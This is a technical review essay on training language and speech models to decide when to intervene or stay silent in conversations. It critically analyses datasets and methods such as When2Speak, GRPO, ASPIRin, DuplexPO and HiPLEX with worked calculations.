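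The comparison with Moshi is weak evidence about timing, because Moshi had only audio. Without the transcript, ModeratorLM itself missed 86% of its turns in generated conversations. Automatic transcripts with 6.7% of the words wrong worked almost as well as perfect ones.

### How Nama and colleagues built When2Speak

*When2Speak*, published by Nama and colleagues in May 2026, extends the DiscussLLM recipe and measures both kinds of error. It keeps the Yahoo! Answers questions and the five types of intervention, but uses stronger OpenAI models to write the conversations. Each of the 16,000 conversations has two to six human speakers and at least 20 exchanges. The prompt combines one of six styles, such as a debate or a talk between experts and novices, with one of five tones. The assistant should speak one to three times, and after each human message it doesn't answer, the model writes ">"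 as the assistant's turn.

The dataset has 216,799 examples, each consisting of up to eight recent messages and the assistant's decision. No conversation has examples in both the training set and the test set. The assistant speaks 1.86 times per conversation on average.

Some of the dataset's properties come straight from the prompt. The assistant makes 86% of its contributions without being addressed. Nama and colleagues describe this as realistic, but they had told the scriptwriter not to let people address the assistant unless a follow-up required it. They present the 2.8% of conversations with no intervention as lessons in staying quiet when a discussion is going well, but the instructions called for at least one intervention every time, so the scriptwriter may simply have failed to follow them.

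### What supervised fine-tuning learned

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B spoke at 73.1% of the turns where it should have stayed silent and missed 12.8% of the turns where it should have spoken. Supervised fine-tuning cut false interruptions to 4.4% but raised misses to 52.1%. Fine-tuning shifted other models' error rates in the same directions, and model size made little difference. Llama-3.3-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters, still missed 48.8% of the turns where it should have spoken.

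Untrained models differed in how often they spoke. On *When2Speak*, Qwen3-4B spoke at 90% of the silent turns, while Qwen3-8B never spoke. But when Bhagtani and colleagues tested untrained Qwen3-8B on *Friends* scripts, it spoke at 89% of the silent moments. Their instructions listed many reasons to speak, whereas those for *When2Speak* emphasised restraint. How often a model speaks before training may therefore depend more on the wording of the instructions than on any fixed tendency.

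The two smallest models, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, collapsed to silence during fine-tuning. Nama and colleagues conclude that models below 4 billion parameters can't overcome the imbalance between silent and speaking examples. The arithmetic suggests a milder reading. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a turn calls for speech as

(0.13 / 0.87) × L,

where L is how many times more likely the conversation so far would be before a "speak" turn than before a "silent" one. A model that picks the more probable answer will speak only if L exceeds 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. A small model that can recognise only weak cues may never find evidence that strong, so it stays silent throughout even though its probabilities still rank the turns usefully. Lowering its threshold might have brought it back to life. The published results give only the final decisions, so we can't tell.

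#### Learning whole replies

All of these models learned to output a single symbol for "speak" rather than a reply. When Nama and colleagues trained models on the assistant's full replies instead, false interruptions fell below 1%, but the models missed 74% to 79% of the turns where they should have spoken. One plausible cause is that the probability of speaking is then split among many possible opening words, while silence still has a single token.

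DiscussLLM's end-to-end model has the same design. Patel and colleagues judged it only on silent turns, where it scored 96.6%. By that measure, the full-reply version of Llama-3.1-8B would score 99.3%, although it missed 77% of its cues to speak. DiscussLLM's model could therefore score 96.6% and still seldom speak when it should.

### GRPO and the collapse to silence

To reduce the misses, Nama and colleagues continued training the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a numerical reward for each. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs, here eight. The software scores them and computes an *advantage* for each one:

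advantage of output i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model should speak on a turn, but only two of its eight samples speak and receive a reward of +1, while the other six stay silent and receive −1. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so speaking gets an advantage of 1.73 and silence gets −0.58. After training, the model will be more likely to speak on similar turns.

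If all eight samples earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, whether the shared reward is high or low. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found this in 28% to 45% of training batches on mathematical problems. Silence decisions are especially exposed to it because there are only two possible answers. If the model speaks with probability q in each sample, all eight agree with probability

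q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

That is under 1% when q is 0.5, but 43% when q is 0.1 and 92% when q is 0.01. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the corresponding result for correct and incorrect answers, and estimates that 85% of groups provided no training signal at the worst point of one training run.

A model that has almost stopped speaking will therefore rarely produce the spoken sample that could correct it, which explains why a collapse lasts. The initial push towards silence comes from groups that still contain both spoken and silent samples. A random batch of 32 prompts from *When2Speak* contains about 28 turns that call for silence and 4 that call for speech, so most of the corrections discourage speaking. Nama and colleagues report that the model collapsed to permanent silence immediately when they trained it on such batches.

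An appendix to *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves a version of this for a much simpler learner. The learner chooses between two actions in two situations, and each situation favours a different action. Its choice depends partly on the situation and partly on a general preference, or bias. At the start of training, the bias grows in proportion to 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the share of the more common situation, so it doesn't grow when the shares are equal and grows at 74% of the maximum rate when ρ is 87%.

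In the simplest version of the proof, the learner may pick the more common action in both situations for a long time, but it eventually overcomes the bias. When a penalty kept the weights small, learners trained on data where the more common action had a share of 70% or more ended up nearly always choosing one action. A fine-tuned language model starts with far more knowledge than this toy learner, so the 70% figure may not carry over, but the bias should still favor the more common action.

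Nama and colleagues prevented the collapse by filling each batch with equal numbers of "speak" and "silent" turns. A remedy that He and colleagues propose would probably not have been enough. It adds artificial reward values to uniform groups so that the model can learn from them again. An all-silent group on a turn that calls for speech would then discourage silence. But all-silent groups on the other turns would reinforce silence, and an unbalanced batch has seven times as many of those.

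### Results in 1,000 turns

With balanced batches, reinforcement learning cut the missed intervention rate from 52.1% to 18.6% and raised the false interruption rate from 4.4% to 22.7%, averaged over three runs. Because "speak" turns are rare, the added false interruptions outnumber the missed interventions avoided. The table applies the error rates to 1,000 turns, of which 130 call for speech.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Right interventions | Wrong interventions | Missed interventions | Share of its remarks that the group wanted |
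|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 113 | 636 | 17 | 15% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62 | 38 | 68 | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 106 | 197 | 24 | 35% |

Before supervised fine-tuning, the assistant interrupted too often. Afterwards, more than half of its contributions were wanted. Reinforcement learning added 44 wanted contributions but also 159 interruptions. By the threshold from the first section, that trade is worthwhile only if a missed contribution is more than three and a half times as bad as an interruption. That might be true in a discussion of drug doses, but it seems unlikely when friends are planning a weekend.

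### Did the asymmetric reward do it?

Nama and colleagues credit the improvement in misses to *asymmetric reward shaping*, a reward that treats the two errors differently. Their reward has four terms:

R = accuracy + timing + type bonus − λ × necessity.

*Accuracy* is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. *Timing* adds or subtracts up to 0.1 and favours contributions that come only slightly early. The *type bonus* adds 0.3 when the assistant is right to speak and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies the intervention as the intended type. The *necessity* term subtracts λ for each false interruption, and the researchers tried three values of λ.

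A penalty on interruptions is an unlikely explanation for why the model now speaks three times as often, because it should make the model quieter. The individual results don't support this explanation either.

| Reward | Runs | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Accuracy and timing | 1 | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Accuracy, timing and type bonus | 1 | 16.5% | 26.2% |
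| All four terms, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| All four terms, λ = 0.25 | 3 | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| All four terms, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| All four terms, λ = 1 | 3 | 21.4% | 19.2% |

The accuracy term alone, which treats misses and interruptions alike, reduced misses to 20.1%. Interruptions did not fall when the penalty on them was raised from 0.25 to 1.

The formula for the advantage explains why the penalty did nothing. Suppose k of the eight samples speak on a turn that calls for silence. Each of those earns −1 − λ, and each silent sample earns +1, so the two rewards differ by 2 + λ. The distance of each reward from the group's mean is proportional to 2 + λ, and so is the standard deviation. When the software divides one by the other, the factor cancels, and speaking gets an advantage of

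−√((8 − k) / k)

whatever the value of λ. With two speaking samples, that is −1.73 for any penalty. If the training worked as Nama and colleagues describe it, the nine runs in the last three rows repeated practically the same experiment, and the differences between them are chance. The timing term cancels for the same reason, since it is the same for every sample that speaks on a given turn. The type bonus could matter only where the judge gave different verdicts within one group.

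Chance could also explain the effect of the type bonus, which Nama and colleagues call the most effective single term. The bonus lowered false interruptions by 3.9 points in one run, but the single run with all four terms and λ at 0.5 had a false interruption rate 5.7 points below the three-run average for the same settings.

Balanced sampling is the more likely cause. On a balanced batch, a model that maximises accuracy should speak whenever the evidence favours speech at all (L > 1). The fine-tuned model had trained on the natural mixture, where L had to exceed 6.7. A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more interruptions, even if the model is no better at telling the two kinds of turn apart.

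A standard measure from signal detection theory can separate skill from willingness to speak. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of turn, with equal spread, and measures the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(1 − false interruption rate) + z(1 − missed intervention rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The untrained model's d′ is 0.52. Supervised fine-tuning raises it to 1.65. After reinforcement learning it is 1.64, and all seven rows of the table fall between 1.61 and 1.67. So supervised fine-tuning taught the model to recognise its moments, and reinforcement learning only made it readier to speak.

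Under the same assumptions, lowering the fine-tuned model's threshold until it made both errors equally often would bring both error rates to about 20%, almost exactly what the accuracy-only run achieved. A developer could probably have gotten most of the benefit by adding a constant to one logit. Nama and colleagues did not try this or supervised fine-tuning on balanced data, though either would have been an easy and informative comparison.

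The results by situation are consistent with this. The fine-tuned model had a Macro F1 of 0.850 when someone had addressed the assistant and 0.707 when nobody had. After reinforcement learning, the scores fell to 0.823 and 0.677, so the model had not improved on the harder, unaddressed cases.

### Correcting for the base rate

Balanced batches fix the collapse, but the model should then speak in half of the training turns and only 13% of the test turns. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) illustrates this kind of shift with a bank that passes a customer's message to a human when its model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After an outage, four in ten are complaints, and the old threshold may no longer send the intended share of messages to staff, even though the model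 and the content of complaints are the same.

If only the frequencies differ, Bayes' rule gives the correction, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains for medical tests developed on artificially balanced groups of patients. For a model that learned from equal shares, a probability p of speech becomes

0.13p / (0.13p + 0.87(1 − p)).

The adjustment lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.13, so the group is more likely than not to want the model to speak only when the unadjusted probability is above 0.87. Subtracting ln 6.7, about 1.9, from the logit for speech has the same effect.

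The formula requires calibrated probabilities, and reinforcement learning tends to make them less calibrated. The accuracy reward encourages the model to choose the better action every time, so its probabilities drift towards 0 and 1 even when the evidence is moderate. As a more practical correction, Nama and colleagues therefore propose trying many thresholds on held-out conversations with the natural mixture and keeping the one that best meets their target of at most 10% false interruptions. Iqbal and colleagues provide some support for using labelled examples in this way. In their tests on text classification, recalibration with labels reduced calibration error far more than a correction without them.

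Nama and colleagues have not reported the result of such a search. With a d′ of 1.64, a false interruption rate of 10% would mean a missed intervention rate of about 36%. In 1,000 turns, the assistant would make about 83 wanted contributions and 87 unwanted ones. That would be a sensible compromise between the fine-tuned and reinforced models, but the assistant would still be far from good.

The correct threshold also depends on the group. If a real chat called for the assistant at only 2% of turns and error rates stayed the same, the reinforced model would make 16 wanted and 222 unwanted contributions per 1,000 turns. The more cautious fine-tuned model would make 10 wanted and 43 unwanted. The 13% figure came from a prompt that called for one to three contributions per conversation, so there is no reason to expect a real group to match it.

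### What generated chats cannot show

People in a generated chat object to being interrupted only if the script has them do so. In *When2Speak*, they react to the assistant in one of four ways set by the prompt: they ask a follow-up question, dispute the point, agree and move on, or ignore it. None of them tells the assistant to be quiet. The data therefore don't show how much harm an interruption does, which a developer needs to know to set the threshold for speaking.

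The labels have the same weakness. The scriptwriter had to supply a clear trigger for the assistant and had access to the reference answer. If it wrote the friends' chat about their weekend, it would probably have the assistant correct Chloe about the museum, since that makes a good scene. It might equally have the assistant name the restaurant, which seems helpful but spoils Chloe's chance to remember it. Either choice would be labelled correct. The quota adds more noise, because after three contributions the scriptwriter should keep the assistant silent even at a moment much like the one where it last spoke.

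The conversations also differ from real chats in ways that could matter for timing. Each centers on one question, and the prompt forbids punctuation, so the training data contains no question marks. Almost all of them include an intervention, whereas a real group may chat for days without needing one. The same pipeline generated the test set, so a model can score well partly by learning patterns specific to the generated text.

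These doubts would remain even if the generated text were convincing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), people who were shown generated and real Reddit discussions side by side mistook the generated ones for human 39% of the time. They were judging whether the participants sounded like people, and a discussion can pass that test even if the assistant speaks at a point where no real group would have wanted it to.

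Using real chats doesn't remove the problem either. For *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected logs from nearly 50 group chats, with everyone's consent, because they doubted that models could reproduce the groups' slang, abbreviations and memes. But GPT-4o chose when a model should intervene, and three people then corrected the test cases. The annotation deliberately favoured speaking, and the researchers set the share of silent examples by how they split the logs. On the test, GPT-4o judged the timing correctly only 58% of the time, while a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters reached 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the large models' low scores to caution, but that caution is an error only if the groups wanted so many interventions.

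Stricter scripts can make the correct answer less subjective. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) uses generated discussions of 180 research papers, with 24 events planted in each discussion. Some are errors that nobody corrects or questions that nobody answers, where the assistant should step in. Each kind is paired with a version that starts the same way, but the participants correct the error or answer the question themselves, so the assistant should stay silent. An assistant that speaks whenever it notices a mistake will get one case in each pair wrong, and so will one that never speaks.

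Their assistant, Jarvis, uses an open model without fine-tuning and follows fixed rules. It speaks only if a problem persists over several turns and a sentence in the paper supports the correction. It stayed silent in 97% of the cases that people had resolved, and stepped in for 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the uncorrected errors. When Oh and colleagues then tested it in live meetings with 23 people, 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem, and all but one of 164 were at least partly correct. The planted events are still based on the assumption that a group wants every unresolved error corrected, but people who are brainstorming or being kind to a nervous colleague may prefer to let one pass.

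## Reinforcement learning for timing in full-duplex speech

Speech developers, unlike developers of group-chat assistants, have large collections of recorded conversations in which each of two speakers has a separate audio channel. A model can listen to one channel and learn to reproduce the other, including its silences, so nobody has to script when it should speak. But two teams that fine-tuned models on such recordings found that much of the timing got worse. Both then used reinforcement learning to reward speaking at the right moment. These rewards made models quicker to reply and in some cases better at waiting, but they teach models very little about which turns they should not respond to.

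### Why imitation falls short

Hsiao and colleagues fine-tuned Moshi on 43 hours of natural conversation and tested it on *Full-Duplex-Bench*. Its takeover rate rose from 49.5% to 63.9% at pauses in recorded talk and fell from 74.8% to 72.3% after finished turns, so both kinds of error became more common. This is weak evidence against learning timing from recordings, because the training seems to have damaged the model's ability to produce coherent English. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, its reply began "Joyful Veal Eh is beneficial".

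Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one speech model mainly on synthetic spoken questions and answers, and another on the same material plus natural conversations from two collections, Fisher (telephone calls) and Seamless. Imitating natural conversations made the second model more cautious. On held-out Seamless conversations, it started speaking at 79.7% of the places where a person had taken a full turn, compared with 91.8% for the first model. On *Full-Duplex-Bench v3*, a later benchmark with hesitant speakers, 4% of its starts interrupted the user, compared with 8% for the first model. But it was also much too slow, with an average delay before replying of 14.24 seconds, up from 7.33.

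Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, give two general reasons for timing failures. Supervised training rewards a model for predicting each token but doesn't score the length of delays or overlaps. The model also trains on conversations in which a person speaks its side, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier speech.

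A third possible reason is that a model trained to imitate people may start late or never if the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose people always reply in some situation, and their starts are spread evenly over ten frames, or 0.8 seconds. A perfect imitator assigns starting a probability of 1/10 in the first frame, 1/9 in the second if it is still silent, and so on, reaching 1/2 only in the ninth. The model therefore starts at the end of the human range. If people reply on only half of these occasions, the probability never rises above about 0.09, and the model never starts.

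Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring what the model does when it runs. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, had already trained a full-duplex model on more than 150,000 preference pairs covering both wording and timing, but those pairs were fixed in advance. ORISE (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model generate its own side of a conversation and automatically scores the resulting audio. According to Ohashi and colleagues, ORISE balanced interruptions and backchannels better than preference training in noisy conditions.

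Li and colleagues criticize ORISE for giving a whole conversation a single score. If the model answers one question promptly and later talks over the user, both decisions receive the same score. Two methods from 2026, ASPIRin and DuplexPO, try to direct the reward more precisely.

### ASPIRin and the choice between speech and silence

ASPIRin's grouping of Moshi's text tokens into silence (padding) and speech (everything else) turns every frame into a choice between two actions. Hsiao and colleagues use GRPO to adjust the probability of this choice rather than the probability of particular words. The reward combines two shares:

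R = (share of the model's utterances that overlap the user by at most 1 second) × (share that start within 1 second of the end of the user's last utterance).

Some tolerance for overlap makes sense. In the CANDOR video calls, 47.9% of speaker changes begin before the previous speaker has finished.

Suppose Moshi hears a two-minute clip and speaks four times.

| Utterance | Overlap with the user | Delay after the user's last utterance | Overlap acceptable | Start prompt |
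|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 0.4 s | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 1.8 s | 0.3 s | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 0 s | 2.5 s | Yes | No |

Three of the four pass each test, so the reward is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. In another attempt at the same clip, Moshi speaks only twice and passes both tests each time, which earns 1 × 1 = 1. ASPIRin compares only two attempts per clip, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards were 1 and 0.56 or 0.57 and 0.56. The size of a mistake therefore matters only if it changes which attempt gets the higher reward.

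#### Results against ordinary GRPO and plain Moshi

Hsiao and colleagues compared ASPIRin with ordinary GRPO, which applies the same reward to individual tokens, and with Moshi itself.

| System | Takeover at synthetic pauses | Takeover at recorded pauses | Takeover after finished turns | Quality of replies after interruptions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.77 |
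| Moshi with a 3-second delay | 46.7% | 49.5% | 74.8% | 3.89 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.2% | 70.4% | 85.7% | 3.25 |
| ASPIRin | 48.2% | 48.6% | 76.5% | 3.73 |

The largest improvement in the table required no training. Moshi tends to open a conversation with a greeting, and the delay gives it three seconds to finish before the user speaks. This halved its takeover rate at pauses. Moshi's near-total failure in the original *Full-Duplex-Bench* results may therefore have been largely due to the timing of its greeting.

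Both trained versions also had the delay, so the fair baseline is the delayed Moshi, and ASPIRin barely improves on it. The percentages work out to two fewer false interruptions across the benchmark's 216 recorded pauses and two more replies across its 119 finished turns. ASPIRin was slightly worse at synthetic pauses. It took over less often in clips that called for a backchannel (36.4% against 43.6%) and replied 0.17 seconds sooner after interruptions, but 0.11 seconds later after ordinary turns. These changes are small and mixed, and could easily be due to chance.

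ASPIRin's advantage over ordinary GRPO is clearer. GRPO made Moshi more talkative everywhere and damaged its language. In one example, a reply about exercise drifted to a friend's dog and was full of "you know". The share of repeated two-word sequences was 0.117 after GRPO and 0.054 after ASPIRin. Ordinary GRPO makes every word in a well-timed attempt more likely, including any filler it contains, so a reward for timing also affects word choice. Hsiao and colleagues did not report the original Moshi's repetition rate, so we can't tell whether ASPIRin left its language intact or only damaged it less than GRPO did.

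#### Summed logits

The formula in the ASPIRin paper scores speech by adding up the logits of all non-padding tokens. This is a flaw because the probability of speaking is the sum of those tokens' probabilities, so it should exponentiate each logit before adding. *HiPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this correctly, and a simplified version of its worked example shows the difference.

Let padding have a logit of 2.0, and let the only words be "hello", "yes" and "thanks", with logits of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. The true probability of speaking is

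(e^1.0 + e^0.7 + e^0.2) / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.7 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45.

Summing the logits gives speech a score of 1.9 and padding a score of 2.0, so the computed probability of speaking is 0.48, which happens to be close to the true value of 0.45. Adding 1 to every logit does not change the model's behaviour or the true probability, because only differences between logits matter. But the summed scores become 4.9 for speech and 3.0 for padding, which raises the computed probability to 0.87.

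With tens of thousands of tokens, adding 0.001 to every logit would shift the sum by tens. The two-way probability would then usually be near 0 or 1 for reasons unrelated to whether the model was about to speak. The code may differ from the published formula, but if it doesn't, ASPIRin trained something other than the model's readiness to speak, which might help explain why it ended up so close to where it started.

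### DuplexPO and the moments when people spoke

DuplexPO, the method of Li and colleagues, trains only on short windows of recorded conversation. Each window runs from one second before a person speaks on the channel that the model will imitate to two seconds after that speech. The model receives the real conversation up to the window and generates four continuations. The method takes at most three windows around full turns and one around a backchannel from each conversation.

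The reward for a continuation is a weighted sum:

R = λ_on × m_on × R_on + λ_bc × m_bc × R_bc + λ_off × m_off × R_off + λ_reg × R_reg.

The λs are fixed weights, and each m is 1 if the window contains the relevant kind of event and 0 if it doesn't.

R_on rewards the model for starting when the person did. If it starts τ seconds away from the person's start,

R_on = exp(−τ² / (2σ²)),

and if it stays silent, R_on = 0. The tolerance σ is smaller for early starts than for late ones.

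R_bc is the reward for backchannels. It is 0 if the model stays silent, 1 if any of its speech falls within the person's backchannel, and e^(−αd) otherwise, where d is the distance in frames.

R_off penalises talking on after the user has interrupted:

R_off = −min(1, max(0, ℓ − ℓ*) / H),

where ℓ is how long the model kept talking, ℓ* is the time it may take to stop, and H sets how quickly the penalty grows.

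R_reg subtracts a penalty β_k for each item on a list of faults, up to a total of 1:

R_reg = −min(1, sum of β_k over the faults that occurred).

#### Faster replies, with some doubts

| System | Full turns started, Fisher | Full turns started, Seamless | Average timing error, Seamless | Reply delay, v3 | Voiced interruptions, v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 87.7% | 80.1% | 2.16 s | 0.44 s | 12% |
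| Baseline without natural conversations | 97.8% | 91.8% | 1.22 s | 7.33 s | 8% |
| Fine-tuned on natural conversations | 97.1% | 79.7% | 1.34 s | 14.24 s | 4% |
| DuplexPO | 100% | 98.0% | 1.03 s | 0.24 s | 5% |

DuplexPO cut the delay from several seconds to a quarter of a second without making voiced interruptions more frequent than in the baseline. The improvement is large, although the baseline's seven-second delay left plenty of room for it. The drop in interruptions from 8% to 5% is less certain because all the interruption rates are whole percentages, which suggests they are based on only about a hundred cases.

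The voiced interruption rate also misses starts during a pause within the user's turn, because it counts only those that overlap the user's voice. A model that begins 0.24 seconds after the user goes quiet could interrupt many hesitations without raising this rate. A second measure is how often the model gives up the floor before the user resumes, which DuplexPO did in 100% of cases, up from 64.8%. Stopping quickly is useful, but waiting would have been better. The takeover rate at pauses would have tested more directly whether the model waits.

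Li and colleagues also examined how training changed the model's decisions. Their fine-tuned model gave the start token a probability above 0.1 in 11% of the Fisher frames in which it stayed silent. DuplexPO started speaking in 71% of that 11%. They conclude that DuplexPO selectively releases starts that the fine-tuned model suppressed, depending on the state of the conversation. A lower threshold for speaking could produce much the same result. Adding 2.2 to the start token's logit would make starting as likely as padding wherever their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, but nobody tried this simpler remedy.

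The paper also reports an improved user experience, as judged only by a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini preferred DuplexPO to the baseline in 20 of 26 Fisher conversations and in 69% of the Seamless conversations where it had a preference. To check the judge, Li and colleagues moved the dialogue model's speech one second earlier or later without changing the words. Gemini preferred the original timing to the earlier version in 21 of 26 cases and to the later version in 18 of 26. It can therefore detect at least early starts, but people may weigh interruptions differently.

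### Can timing be trained separately from content?

ASPIRin and DuplexPO share the idea that a developer can train *when* a model speaks without changing *what* it would say. DuplexPO's results support this idea. Its reward ignores the meaning of the words, yet accuracy did not fall on any of six knowledge and reasoning tests. On spoken factual questions from Llama Questions, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.3%, and two instruction-following scores also rose.

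Jung and colleagues tested the separation more directly. They split the probability of each word into two factors,

P(word) = P(the model emits some word) × P(this word, given that it emits one),

and applied the timing reward only to the first. A separate reward from a language-model judge, for relevant and coherent replies, applied only to the second. When they removed the judge's reward and trained on timing alone, the rated quality of replies after interruptions fell to 2.33 out of 5. It was 4.08 with both rewards and 3.77 before training.

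The split is mathematically exact, but the same weights produce both factors, so training one also changes the other. Ordinary GRPO without the judge's reward scored 3.86, so separating the factors did not protect quality here. Ohashi and colleagues applied GRPO to Moshi's ordinary text tokens and also found that quality depended on a reward for content, dropping from 3.58 to 3.05 when they removed it.

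DuplexPO may have avoided this damage because it updates the model only in a few short windows and penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. It also started from a different model, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Until somebody tests these explanations, it is safer to include a reward for content than to rely on the separation alone.

### What the rewards teach about silence

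Timing rewards mostly train the behavior *DuplexAct* tests as Wait, which is holding back until the user has finished. They do little to teach a model to stay silent for a whole turn when the remark was meant for someone else or needed no answer.

#### Turns that never enter the score

ASPIRin computes its reward only from the utterances that a model produces. In the worked example, the attempt with two well-timed remarks earned the maximum of 1, and it would have earned the same if the model had ignored five questions in between. Staying silent never lowers the reward, even when somebody wanted an answer, so a model can't learn from this reward which silences were appropriate. The reward is also undefined for an attempt with no utterances, since both shares become 0/0.

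The reward can encourage unnecessary replies. Suppose in the attempt with four utterances, the user also sighed "Who knows why I bother?" and the model promptly offered an explanation without overlapping. Four of the model's five utterances would then pass each test, and the reward would rise from 0.56 to 0.64. Remarks shorter than a second also always pass the overlap test, because they can't overlap the user for more than a second.

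DuplexPO has a different limitation. A person spoke in every training window, so staying silent throughout a window is always a mistake. A model that does so earns no reward for timing, and the settings in the appendix add a penalty of 0.5 for the missed event and 0.02 for padding near the moment when it should have started.

The same appendix lists a penalty of 0.5 for "unwarranted starts", but it can apply only inside the windows. Before a full turn, the window is the last second before the person spoke, when starting would be premature rather than unwanted. The long stretches in which the person only listened contain no windows, so the reward never covers a decision to stay silent during them. The measures on Fisher and Seamless have the same bias. They check whether the model starts where a person started, so a model that also started in many other places could still score 100%.

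Li and colleagues tried one reward that doesn't depend on what the person did. The SoulX-Duplug module labelled the user's speech as it arrived, and the reward measured whether the model's action suited each label. In principle, such a reward can favor silence at any moment. The resulting model started only 84.5% of full turns on Seamless, compared with DuplexPO's 98.0%, and its voiced interruption rate was 4% instead of 5%. However, Li and colleagues applied this reward to the same windows, so the model could not learn from it to pass up a turn.

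Most of this work also uses a recording as the user. *CharDuplex* points out that what the user says should depend on how the model responds, but prerecorded speech can't change. A recorded speaker keeps talking when interrupted, so the data don't show how much harm an interruption does, as with generated group chats. *CharDuplex* trains with a simulated user instead of a recording, although its purpose is to keep the assistant in character.

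Chen, Ji and colleagues argue more broadly in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* that common automatic measures of interaction rely on superficial proxies such as behavioural statistics. For example, such statistics can measure whether a reply was prompt, but not whether it was wanted.

#### Paying for silence through a pause

Ohashi and colleagues, who include researchers at Kyutai, reward silence explicitly. From recorded conversations, they extract long utterances in which the speaker pauses and the other person says nothing. The model earns the reward on these segments only if it makes at most a very short sound throughout. On other segments, it earns rewards for prompt replies, well-placed backchannels and quick responses after an interruption.

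Removing the silent segments from training made the model more likely to start speaking in a gap. Takeover at recorded pauses rose from 42% to 74%, and the average reply delay fell from 0.12 to 0.05 seconds. Removing the turn-taking segments instead lowered takeover at pauses to 29% and increased the delay to 0.30 seconds.

Trained on Fisher with all the segments, Moshi made fewer errors of both kinds. It took over at 90 of the 216 recorded pauses, down from 114 before training, and after 115 of the 119 finished turns, up from 88. If takeovers at pauses count as false interruptions and failures to take over after finished turns count as missed interventions, d′ rises from 0.57 to 2.03. Moshi thus became much better at telling pauses from finished turns, whereas reinforcement learning seemed to change only how willing Nama and colleagues' group-chat model was to speak. Audio from real conversations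 may contain cues to the end of a turn that Moshi had not yet learned to use.

The improvement in waiting did not replicate as well in another laboratory. Jung and colleagues tested the released Moshi model that Kyutai had trained on Seamless. It replied after 99% of finished turns, as expected, but took over at 60% of recorded pauses instead of the reported 46%, and at every synthetic pause instead of 31%. Ohashi and colleagues added silence before each clip so that Moshi could finish its greeting first, whereas Jung and colleagues started the clips at once. That may explain the difference, but if the model waits well only after an initial silence, it has learned less than the original figures suggest.

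#### The collapse to silence returns

Rewarding a model for silence can make it stay silent too often. When Jung and colleagues trained PersonaPlex, a model related to Moshi that takes instructions about its role and voice, it collapsed to near-silence. Halving the learning rate only delayed the collapse. They attribute it to the initial model interrupting so often that penalties for speaking dominated early training. They prevented it by increasing the weight on replying promptly and reducing the penalty for talking over an interruption.

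The repaired model was still quieter than the original. Its takeover rate fell from 42.6% to 21.8% at recorded pauses, but also from 88.2% to 71.4% after finished turns. The d′ calculated from these rates hardly changed (1.37 before and 1.34 after), so the model seems to have become quieter without getting better at distinguishing pauses from finished turns. Jung and colleagues consider the takeover rate misleading here and report that, by another measure, the model produced words after the end of a turn more often than before.

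Their method, HiPLEX, also shows how a penalty for lateness can suppress speech. Suppose the user finishes at 5 seconds and the model starts its reply at 8. Ordinary GRPO applies the penalty to the whole attempt, including the decision to start, which makes the model less likely to reply at all. HiPLEX applies the penalty only to the frames in which the model was waiting. If the reply is well timed, HiPLEX credits the frame in which it began.

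Which frames get credit matters a great deal. As a control, Jung and colleagues gave credit to the same number of frames at random. The resulting Moshi took over at only 2.8% of recorded pauses, a very good rate on its own, but it replied after only 6.7% of finished turns. HiPLEX took over at 30.6% of pauses and replied after 100% of finished turns.

HiPLEX also handles groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. If all 16 attempts fail to answer a turn, it sets their advantage to −1.5 instead of zero, which discourages waiting. It does the same when all 16 miss a backchannel, and uses −1.0 when none resumes after an interruption. It has no similar rule for groups in which every attempt talks through a pause, so this safeguard works only against excessive silence.

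#### Speech that is not for the model

Even the rewards for silence in these two projects train a model only to wait. In the pause segments, the user hasn't finished speaking. In the turn-taking segments, the user finishes and the other person always replies. A model trained on both can simply learn to stay quiet until the user has finished and then speak. That rule works well on the telephone, but if the friends in the chat were talking aloud, an assistant following it would answer Ana's question about the train before Ben could.

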